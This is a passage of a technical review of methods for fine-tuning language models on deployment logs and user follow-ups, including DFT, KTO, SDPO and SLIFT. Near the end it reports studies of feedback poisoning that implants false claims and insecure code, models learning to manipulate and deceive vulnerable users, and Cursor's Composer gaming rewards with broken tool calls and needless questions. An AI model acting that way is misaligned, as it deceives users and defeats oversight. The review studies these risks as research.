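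Some of DFT's gains in maths may come from this sharpening. At temperature 1, a model trained with DFT samples unlikely tokens less often than one trained with SFT. Yu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On Minerva Math, a benchmark of technical problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 26.1% of problems on the first attempt after DFT and 17.7% after SFT. Given 16 attempts at each problem, it solved 40.1% at least once after DFT and 50.0% after SFT.

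Sharpening also matters for a model trained on its own unfiltered responses. Under plain SFT, the average first update is zero. If 70% of the model's responses are good, DFT multiplies the update from each good response by 0.7 and from each bad one by 0.3, so the average update is +0.084 toward the good response. If 60% are bad, the average is +0.048 toward the bad response. DFT would therefore strengthen whichever kind of response the model already gives more often.

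### Weights from entropy, new targets and masks

DFT does badly where the model knows little, because nearly every token it should learn is improbable. Wang and colleagues designed Dynamic Entropy Fine-Tuning (DEFT) to avoid this. It gives a token the weight

$$w_t = p_t^{\alpha_t}, \qquad \alpha_t = \sum_{v} p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})^2,$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponent is near 0 when the model spreads its probability widely, which makes DEFT behave like SFT, and near 1 when the model is sure, which makes it behave like DFT. Suppose the recorded token has a probability of 0.05. If one other token has 0.9, the weight is about 0.09. If 20 tokens have 0.05 each, it is 0.86.

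Wang and colleagues tested this on puzzles based on pictures made of text characters, which the models could hardly solve. Qwen2.5-7B solved 43.0% after DEFT, 0.8% after SFT and none with DFT's rule. No method reached 4% on the three other models.

With a fixed exponent $\alpha$ below 1, the corresponding loss is lowest when the model matches the data distribution at temperature $1-\alpha$. An exponent of 0.5 would turn 30% bad responses into 16%. (Wang and colleagues state that the best prediction is always the data distribution itself, but this holds only as $\alpha$ approaches 0. At $\alpha=1$ with 30% bad responses, matching the data costs 0.42 and always giving the good answer costs 0.30.)

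Xie and colleagues look at the loss's target, the distribution it aims for at each position. They show that with a weight $w_t$ between 0 and 1, the target is

$$Q_t = w_t\,\delta_{y_t} + (1-w_t)\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\delta_{y_t}$ puts all probability on the recorded token. The rest of the target is whatever the model already believes. For a recorded token with probability 0.05, DFT's target is only 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or just under 0.10.

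The paper's own method, TARGET-SFT, keeps DFT's weight but replaces the second term with a blend of the model's predictions and those of a teacher, usually the instruction-tuned version of the same model. It had the best average score in all ten combinations of model and dataset. After training on NuminaMath-CoT, for example, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 38.1% with TARGET-SFT, 32.9% with DFT's rule and 16.7% with SFT. The teacher adds outside information about which token should come next, but it doesn't judge whether the recorded response was good.

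Yu and colleagues combine probability and entropy in a method called RankTuner. It compares the recorded token's rank among the model's predictions with the rank one would expect from the model's uncertainty, and raises the weight if the token ranks worse than expected:

$$S_t = (p_t\,s_t)^{-K_t}, \qquad K_t = \frac{1}{[\log_2(\max(R_t, s_t)+1)]^2}.$$

$R_t$ is the token's rank and $s_t$ is a lower bound on the expected rank. If the entropy $H_t$ is at least 2 bits, $s_t = 2^{H_t}/4 + 1$. Otherwise, $s_t$ is 2 minus the highest token probability at that position. Yu and colleagues multiply $S_t$ by $p_t$ for maths and use $S_t$ alone for general fine-tuning. After training on 10,000 maths examples with this weighting, Qwen3-8B solved 36.3% of the competition problems in OlympiadBench at the first attempt and 64.0% within 16 attempts. With DFT, it solved 35.1% and 58.2%.

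Liu and colleagues' method, EKSFT, removes some tokens from the loss altogether. In each batch, it masks a fixed share of tokens where the model's entropy is highest and the same share where its predictions have moved furthest from the original model's. Extra loss terms then keep the predictions at these positions varied and close to the original model's. Qwen3-4B solved 68.4% of problems within 32 attempts after EKSFT, compared with 63.3% after SFT, while its first-attempt accuracy barely changed.

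### Positive and signed weights

In their position paper, Shen and colleagues sort methods like these by the values that the weights can take. Positive weights, including zero, treat bad tokens as noise to ignore or play down. Signed weights can also be negative, which makes a token less likely and so can push the model away from harmful or invented text. (Their table lists DFT's weight as $1-p$, the reverse of the actual rule.)

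The distinction matters for mixed data because ignoring a bad habit doesn't remove it from a model that already has it. But a negative weight needs a reason, and all four signed methods in their table take the sign from outside the model, for example from labels for false or harmful text. Users' follow-ups could also provide it. Negative weights also need a limit, because the loss on such a token keeps falling as its probability approaches zero, and Shen and colleagues warn that this kind of training can damage a model's general abilities.

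### Flattery and correction

Suppose a user asks for feedback on a weak business plan. The model gives a probability of 0.9 to "Great" as the first word and 0.05 to "Unfortunately", with the rest spread thinly over other words. The log contains one response that opens with the flattery and one that opens with the correction the user needed. The weights on their first tokens would be:

| Method | Flattering token | Correction |
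|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 | 1 |
| DFT | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| DEFT | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| RankTuner, maths setting | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| RankTuner, general setting | 1.01 | 3.17 |

If both tokens came up at the same point in training, EKSFT would mask both or neither, because the entropy and the distance from the original model depend on the text before the token, not on the token itself.

These weights measure how well the recorded token matches the model's existing predictions. With equal numbers of the two responses, SFT would at first change the score of "Great" by −0.40 and that of "Unfortunately" by +0.45, so the model would become more candid. Under DFT the changes are +0.02 and +0.001, and the model would keep flattering people. If 70% of the responses opened with "Unfortunately", DFT would eventually favour it, but its score would at first rise by only 0.02, compared with 0.65 under SFT.

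RankTuner's general setting gives the correction more weight, but only because the model assigned it a low probability. An insult with the same probability and rank would get the same weight.

The argument about worlds A and B applies here too, because weights calculated only from the texts and the starting model are the same in both. Shen and colleagues describe the danger as the blind leading the blind. Models can assign high confidence to false statements, and a method that relies on that confidence will then reinforce them.

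### Errors that tend to be improbable

Low probability is still useful evidence of some kinds of error. A capable model assigns low probability to garbled text, most typos, and wrong dates for events that its training data covers well. Wu and colleagues suggest that DFT may work partly because text that is hard to predict is more likely to be noise.

There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose each position has one right token, and errors replace a share $\varepsilon$ of the recorded tokens with tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of size $V$. Under DFT, the average loss is

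$$(1-\varepsilon)(1-p_{\text{right}}) + \varepsilon\left(1-\frac{1}{V}\right).$$

The second term doesn't depend on the model's predictions, so the errors don't change the optimum, though they would under the standard loss. Researchers who study image and text classifiers call such losses noise-tolerant. *Introducing Fractional Classification Loss for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) cites earlier work showing that mean absolute error is noise-tolerant and cross-entropy is not. For a single right answer, mean absolute error is proportional to $1-p$, which is DFT's loss.

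Improbable tokens include both good and bad ones. Yu and colleagues inserted an irrelevant sentence into 10% of 1,000 maths solutions and ranked all the tokens by probability. The least probable tenth contained 40% of the inserted tokens, four times what chance would give. But inserted tokens made up only 3% of that tenth, so a rule that suppressed improbable tokens would mostly have suppressed tokens from the original solutions. Wu and colleagues found that the tokens with the lowest probabilities after DFT were mainly punctuation and ordinary words such as "the" and "let". These are not errors, though suppressing them may do little harm.

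Long errors are harder to suppress than isolated ones. In "It is Lyon, which lies on the Rhône", DFT would give "Lyon" a weight of 0.02, but the words after it follow naturally from it, so they could get weights close to 1. DFT would then barely train the model to start the wrong answer, but would still train it to continue one.

On mixed data, probability-based weights like DFT's should therefore help most with typos, stray text and scattered mistakes on subjects the model knows well. They may also slow the learning of crude harmful advice, to which a safety-trained model would assign low probability. They should not help with flattery, padding, needless refusals or popular misconceptions if the model already tends to produce them. They could make the results worse if the good responses in the log are the unusual ones.

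### Evidence from flawed data

These predictions remain largely untested. The main experiments on DFT, DEFT, TARGET-SFT, RankTuner and EKSFT used curated or synthetic data, and none compared datasets with different known shares of bad responses. Yu and colleagues used their corrupted solutions to rank tokens but did not train a model on them. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) includes a rate of wrong labels in its mathematical analysis of losses like these, but a single error rate doesn't describe flattery that recurs in the same words.

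In *The Quality-Utility Paradox* (2026), training on responses with high reward scores made small models worse at maths with both SFT and DFT, so changing the token weights did not solve the problem. This evidence is indirect because the responses were unsuitable for the models rather than bad.

*TAME* (Masud and Parvez, 2026) studied emergent misalignment from 6,849 examples of harmful medical advice. It took models that such data had already misaligned and measured how much the fine-tuning had raised the probability of each response token. The top 5% of tokens accounted for 32% of the total effect. In Llama, these tokens were more often expressions of unwarranted certainty than medical terms. Masking the small share of tokens that scored highest and training again reduced misalignment by a factor of 23 in Llama and 36 in Qwen, while masking the same number of random tokens made no difference.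 But finding the high-scoring tokens required a model that was already misaligned, so someone had to know that the data was harmful before choosing what to mask.

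## Using follow-up messages to reward and penalise

To weaken a model's existing bad habit, training needs outside information about which responses or tokens are bad, and a loss that remains stable while lowering their probability. Users' follow-up messages are one possible source of this information.

### A loss that pushes tokens down

The simplest penalty reverses the sign of the standard loss, so that training minimises $\log p$ for an unwanted token. Each step then lowers the token's score in proportion to $1-p$. The decrease is small when the token is likely and grows as it becomes less likely, so training keeps lowering the score even when the token has almost disappeared.

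Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, used a different penalty for an unwanted token $c$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{UL}} = -\log(1-p_c).$$

This lowers the token's score by $p_c$, so the push fades as the token becomes rare:

| Probability of the unwanted token | Push down, reversed SFT | Push down, unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
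| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The lost probability goes to the other tokens, mostly to those the model already favours. The model from the previous section opens its feedback on a weak business plan with "Great" 90% of the time and "Unfortunately" 5% of the time. Unlikelihood training on "Great" lowers its score by 0.90 and raises the score of "Unfortunately" by 0.45. But if "Wonderful" had the 5% instead, its score would rise by the same 0.45 and the model would learn to flatter with a different word, because a penalty alone doesn't specify what the model should write instead.

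Welleck and colleagues wanted to stop models from repeating themselves. With greedy decoding, 43% of the short word sequences in their standard model's text were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. They kept the standard loss for the correct next token and added the penalty for words that had already appeared. In a second version, they had the model write continuations and penalised the repeated phrases in them. Both versions made the text less repetitive, and the second took fewer than 1,500 updates.

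Penalising false tax advice requires someone to mark the response as bad, because a program can't find such errors on its own the way it can find repeated phrases.

### Learning from separate good and bad marks

Many methods that use such marks, including Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), need pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. But deployment logs usually have only one response per prompt. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that needs only a good or bad mark for each response.

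KTO compares the model in training, $p_\theta$, with a frozen copy of the starting model, $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

$$r = \log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

This is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. A reference point $z_0$ estimates how far the model has moved from the starting copy overall. The loss on one response is

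$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\left[1-\sigma(\beta(r-z_0))\right] & \text{if the response is marked good,} \\ \lambda_U\left[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-r))\right] & \text{if it is marked bad.} \end{cases}$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\beta$ sets how soon the loss levels off, and the two $\lambda$ values set the weights of good and bad examples.

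The levelling-off limits the penalty. With the usual $\beta$ of 0.1, the push on a bad response is strongest when $r = z_0$ and falls to 7% of that strength when $r$ is 40 lower. For a 400-token response, a drop of 40 makes each token only about 10% less likely on average, so KTO's push weakens after quite a small change per token.

The push also fades when training makes a response marked good much less likely, or one marked bad much more likely. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as protection against labelling errors, because such a response may have the wrong mark. They acknowledge that it could also keep KTO from learning from examples that are correct but hard to learn. The protection is missing at the start of training, when $r$ is zero for every response, so a wrong mark has its full effect until other examples push the other way. Like value estimates, KTO can't correct for users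 who consistently reward flattery.

A 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, after KTO and 40.0% after DPO on the same preference data. It scored 50.0% when KTO used only one response per prompt. In another test, KTO still did better than DPO after Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the good examples and gave the rest more weight.

They recommend giving the good examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. In the WildChat conversations that Shi and colleagues examined, dissatisfaction was about 2.5 times as common as satisfaction, so each praised response would need roughly 2.5 to 3.7 times the weight of a criticised one. This would put the most weight on praise, and users in these logs sometimes praise the model for going along with improper requests.

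### Training on feedback from real logs

Liu and colleagues tried KTO on responses that their automatic detector had marked as praised or criticised. They also tried SFT on new responses by GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs. In one version, GPT-4o-mini answered the original prompts from scratch. In another, it read the criticised response and the user's complaint and wrote an improved response.

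They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, using 20,000 conversations for each SFT run. The table shows scores on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-turn questions, and on 500 longer and harder questions from WildBench.

| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| **LMSYS-Chat-1M** | | | | |
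| KTO | 6.09 | 21.3 | 3.88 | −18.8 |
| New answers, random prompts | 6.37 | 28.9 | 6.02 | 49.0 |
| New answers, criticised prompts | 6.53 | 28.7 | 5.87 | 49.0 |
| Answers rewritten to meet the complaint | 6.68 | 24.5 | 5.86 | 41.5 |
| **WildChat** | | | | |
| KTO | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers, random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers, criticised prompts | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
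| Answers rewritten to meet the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

KTO hardly changed Vicuna's MT-Bench score and lowered its WildBench score with both logs. It improved Mistral, though far less than SFT on new answers did. In an earlier check, most of the messages that the detector labelled as criticism or praise were neither, or were the opposite of their label, so these results don't show how KTO would do with accurate labels.

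Rewriting the answers to address the user's complaint gave the best MT-Bench score in three of the four comparisons. On WildBench, rewriting did worse than answering from scratch in all four, and Vicuna ended with a lower score than it started with. Having GPT-4o-mini answer random prompts gave the best WildBench results, so the stronger model, rather than the users' feedback, accounted for much of the benefit.

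Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's prompts are clear and detailed, and that training on rewritten answers teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes instead of following the prompt. Their comparison of the LMSYS answers supports this. A reward model scored the rewritten answer above the answer from scratch 48% of the time when given the complaint along with the prompt, but 19% of the time when given only the original prompt. SFT trains on the original prompt alone, so the model learns to give answers that fit a request that isn't in the prompt.

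### Rescoring a response after the follow-up

Kleine Buening and colleagues use the follow-up without writing a new response. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has the model score the same response twice. The first time, the model sees only the conversation so far, $x$. The second time, the prompt also contains the follow-up, $o$, with a note that this is a future user message to use as a guide. The difference between the two log-probabilities of a token is its *token-level advantage*:

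$$A_i = \log\frac{p_\theta(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}.$$

Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one.

In the earlier example about whether water is wet, the model answers "YES, water is wet." and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only". With invented probabilities, the calculation could go like this:

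| Token | Before the follow-up | With the follow-up | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.41 |
| , | 0.50 | 0.02 | −3.22 |
| water | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.34 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| wet | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

In these numbers, almost all the penalty falls on the comma, where the response should have ended. Once the comma is there, the rest of the response is about as likely with the complaint as without it.

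Each score changes by the advantage times the change SFT would make. The score of "YES" rises by 0.41 × 0.40 = 0.16, and that of the comma falls by 3.22 × 0.50 = 1.61. If the end marker has a probability of 0.40 at the comma's position, its score rises by 3.22 × 0.40 = 1.29. The model therefore becomes more likely to stop after "YES", whereas SFT would have raised the comma's score by 0.50.

The penalty also has a natural limit, because the advantage reaches zero when the two probabilities match. SDPO can therefore be understood as training the model to behave without the follow-up as it would behave with it. Formally, it minimises

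$$\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i})\,\|\,\bar p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, o, y_{<i})\right),$$

where the bar means that each update treats the second distribution as fixed. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, when the model itself wrote the response, the update from token-level advantages equals the gradient of this sum on average. The target can shift between updates, because the same parameters produce both distributions.

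They also show that, under idealised assumptions, the advantage of a whole response equals the reward it gives the user, apart from a normalising term. One assumption is that the model uses Bayes' rule to treat the follow-up as evidence about the response. For real complaints, this would give the wrong result. A user is much more likely to write "I said YES or NO only" after the long answer than after a plain "YES", so Bayes' rule would raise the long answer's probability. The derivation avoids this by assuming that users are more likely to send messages associated with a higher reward. In practice, SDPO works on complaints because the model treats them as instructions for a better answer.

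### Gains on WildFeedback and WildChat

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on the 14,000 WildFeedback conversations that have follow-ups. They also trained Qwen3-8B on a random WildChat sample of the same size. The table shows each score before and after SDPO.

| Model and data | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
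| Qwen3-4B, WildFeedback | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, WildFeedback | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT, WildFeedback | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO, WildFeedback | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, unfiltered WildChat | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 13.7 → 14.0 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

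The only clear loss on WildFeedback was Qwen3-4B's 1.2 points on hard maths and coding prompts. Most of the other changes were small gains, and those of a few tenths of a point could be chance. Still, plain SFT on the same responses had sharply lowered most of Qwen3-4B's scores, so using the follow-ups made a large difference. (Creative writing was an exception, where plain SFT raised the score from 8.0 to 12.6.)

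When trained on unfiltered WildChat, Qwen3-8B gained about half as much on AlpacaEval and IFEval as it did with WildFeedback, and it lost 0.6 points on hard prompts. WildFeedback keeps only the roughly 3% of WildChat that shows signs of feedback, so a random sample of WildChat contains many follow-ups that the model can learn little from.

Follow-up messages that change the subject mostly have little effect in SDPO. In one example, the assistant drafts an email and the user then asks for 27 × 4. The second prompt barely changes the probabilities of the email's tokens, so the advantages are close to zero. Plain SFT would have trained on every token of that email. However, Kleine Buening and colleagues found that changes of subject sometimes produced slightly positive advantages, especially for tokens the model had been unsure about. Users often don't mention failures, so SDPO could slightly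 reinforce a wrong answer when a user accepts it and moves on.

SDPO can also adapt a model to one person. Kleine Buening and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to simulate a user who liked short, casual and simple answers. After 50 interactions, the trained Qwen3-4B beat the original in more than 85% of comparisons judged by the simulator, and after 200 it won more than 95%. When the simulated user's preferences were reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted to the new ones. In a separate experiment, one of the simulated users disliked filler praise, and the model learned to leave it out. Follow-up messages can therefore reduce this kind of flattery if users object to it.

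### Separating corrections from refinements

SDPO puts the whole follow-up into the second prompt, so it learns a user's passing wish in the same way as a correction. Li, Pan and colleagues designed SLIFT, published in August 2026, to separate the two. It splits each follow-up into corrections, optional refinements and unusable content. It then trains two adapters (small sets of extra parameters) on the corrections and refinements while the original model stays frozen.

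The first adapter, the Generalist, learns from the corrections. It uses a version of SDPO in which the second prompt contains only the corrections, and its loss has another term that keeps it near the original model:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_G\,\|\,p_H) + \lambda_B\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_G\,\|\,p_B).$$

Here $p_G$ is the Generalist's distribution, and $p_H$ and $p_B$ are the original model's distributions with and without the corrections. The best $p_G$ is a compromise, proportional to $p_H^{1/(1+\lambda_B)}\,p_B^{\lambda_B/(1+\lambda_B)}$. With SLIFT's $\lambda_B = 0.5$, the probability of the comma in the water example would settle at about 7%, between 50% without the complaint and 2% with it (treating all other tokens at that position as one).

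The second adapter, the Specialist, learns from the refinements. It reads the prompt and the Generalist's answer, then either accepts the answer or writes a short note on what to improve. If there is a note, the Generalist revises its answer once. In the earlier example, where a user corrects a factual error and also asks for a kitchen analogy, the Generalist learns from the correction. The Specialist could learn to suggest an analogy only when a new prompt or answer calls for one. SLIFT doesn't train on unusable content.

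Li, Pan and colleagues first tested SLIFT on MemoryBench, with its simulated users. The table shows the average score on tasks held out from training.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Ministral3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 49.2 | 49.8 |
| SFT | 48.6 | 49.3 |
| DPO | 47.8 | 48.4 |
| SDPO | 49.6 | 48.7 |
| SLIFT, Generalist only | 51.9 | 51.4 |
| SLIFT | 55.9 | 53.2 |

SFT in this table trained on rewritten responses rather than the raw logs. For each interaction, the original model extracted rules from the feedback and used them to rewrite its logged response. DPO used the rewritten response as the preferred one and the logged response as the rejected one. SFT and DPO ran for up to eight passes over the data at 25 times SLIFT's learning rate, while SLIFT ran for two passes. SFT and DPO might have done better with fewer passes or a lower learning rate.

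Unlike the other methods in the table, full SLIFT can revise its answers, so the Generalist alone is the fairer comparison. It accounts for 2.7 of the 6.7 points gained by Qwen3-8B and 1.6 of the 3.4 gained by Ministral. Some of the remaining gain may come from the second attempt, although the Specialist led to changes in at most 18% of Ministral's answers in any group of tasks.

Using real feedback from WildFB, SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score from 44.5 to 47.7 and its IFEval score from 82.6 to 86.4. With the Generalist alone, the scores were 47.0 and 84.4. The MMLU-Pro score stayed about the same.

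SDPO lowered all four scores in this test for both models. Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score fell to 41.8, although Kleine Buening and colleagues had improved the same model with SDPO on related data. The two groups used different selections from WildChat, and Li, Pan and colleagues trained an adapter with SDPO, as they did with the other methods. SDPO was also a rival to their own method. Its benefit on real logs remains uncertain until someone repeats the experiment under both sets of conditions.

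It is also unclear how much it helps to separate refinements from corrections. Li, Pan and colleagues trained the Generalist on both together. On WildFB, this lowered Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score from 47.0 to 44.6, close to the untrained model's score, while Ministral's rose slightly, from 64.3 to 64.6. Learning refinements as default behaviour seems to harm Qwen3-8B but not Ministral.

### When the model misunderstands or defers

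Both methods depend on how well the model interprets feedback. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the small gains in the Olmo models and the mixed results in Qwen3-4B. If a user writes only "that's wrong" and the model can't produce the right answer, it may assign less probability to its first answer but has little basis for choosing a better one.

A model can also agree too readily with the user. Suppose two models correctly answer that the capital of France is Paris, each with a probability of 0.80, and the user replies that it is Lyon. One model might still give "Paris" a probability of 0.78 in the second scoring, for an advantage of −0.03. The other might defer to the user and give it 0.30, for an advantage of −0.98. SDPO would then make the second model less likely to answer "Paris", even when no user objects. The idealised argument for SDPO doesn't rule this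 out, because the reward in it is the user's own.

Logs from other models, such as WildChat, cause a further problem, because SDPO's theory assumes that the model in training wrote the responses. An exact correction would require the probabilities that the original models gave to their tokens, which aren't available. Li, Pan and colleagues show that the resulting error in the Generalist's update is at most

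$$2G\,D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\nu_{\mathrm{log}}, \nu_\theta),$$

where $G$ is an upper limit on the gradient for any partial response and $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ measures how much the logged partial responses differ from the model's own. The error could therefore be large when the model writes very differently from the log. Off-policy data can't explain all of SDPO's weak results, however, because each model learned from its own responses on MemoryBench.

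Training again on logs collected from the updated model may help. Li, Pan and colleagues trained the Qwen3-8B Generalist on half of the MemoryBench tasks, had the updated model answer the other half, and trained it again on the new simulated feedback. Its score rose from 49.2 to 52.7 and then to 54.3.

Finally, these methods learn nothing directly from the many responses that have no follow-up, so a mistake that makes users leave may go uncorrected.

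### Deliberate manipulation

Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that SDPO can't by itself distinguish benign from adversarial feedback. They suggest that developers could put principles in the second prompt to guide how the model interprets a follow-up, but they did not test this.

There appears to be no published test of deliberate manipulation through SDPO. The closest evidence is about votes. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated an ordinary user who could only write prompts and vote on the responses. They trained Zephyr-7B with KTO on 2,000 examples, 10% of them malicious and the rest from an ordinary feedback dataset.

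On multiple-choice questions, the model went from choosing a false claim about an invented animal 5% of the time to choosing it 65% of the time. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check of its abilities would probably have missed the manipulation.

Even with 10,000 examples, half of them malicious, the false claims appeared in only 16% of open-ended answers. Insecure code was much more common, appearing in 60% of open-ended solutions with just the original 200 malicious examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already write than to replace what it has learned about the world.

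A large amount of honest feedback gave little protection. On the multiple-choice questions about financial news, models trained on 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones still chose the false answer 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues explain that the malicious examples all shift the model in the same direction, while most ordinary feedback is about other things and doesn't counteract them. With DPO, the effects were weaker, at 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% in open-ended answers. The models were small, and commercial systems may have safeguards that the study couldn't examine.

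A follow-up message can contain much more detail than a vote, which might make malicious messages more effective against SDPO. But SDPO compares probabilities before and after the message, and these may hardly change if the model identifies the message as irrelevant or dishonest. Only a direct test could show which effect matters more.

Training on feedback can also lead the model to manipulate its users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) used reinforcement learning to train models on simulated user feedback such as thumbs-ups. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get approval. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else, so an average over all users could easily hide the manipulation.

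### Training on live use

Companies seldom publish detailed results from training on live feedback. One exception is OpenAI's account of its sycophantic GPT-4o update. Another is from Cursor, the maker of an AI coding tool, which in March 2026 described how it trained its Composer model on real use. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, Cursor turns users' interactions into rewards and can release an improved version as often as every five hours.

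Frequent updates keep the data close to what the current model would write. Cursor says that its rewards are still noisy and need large batches, and that off-policy training would be even harder. Off-policy training would also increase the risk of reinforcing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. One version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and its users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Cursor reported these figures itself, and the gains are modest. Coding suits this approach unusually well because a company can observe whether users keep an edit. A company whose chatbot gives tax advice has no comparable way to find out whether the advice was right.

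Composer also learned to get around the rewards. According to the programming site daily.dev's summary of Cursor's post, the model produced broken tool calls to avoid negative rewards and put off edits by asking unnecessary questions, since it couldn't be penalised for an edit it hadn't made.
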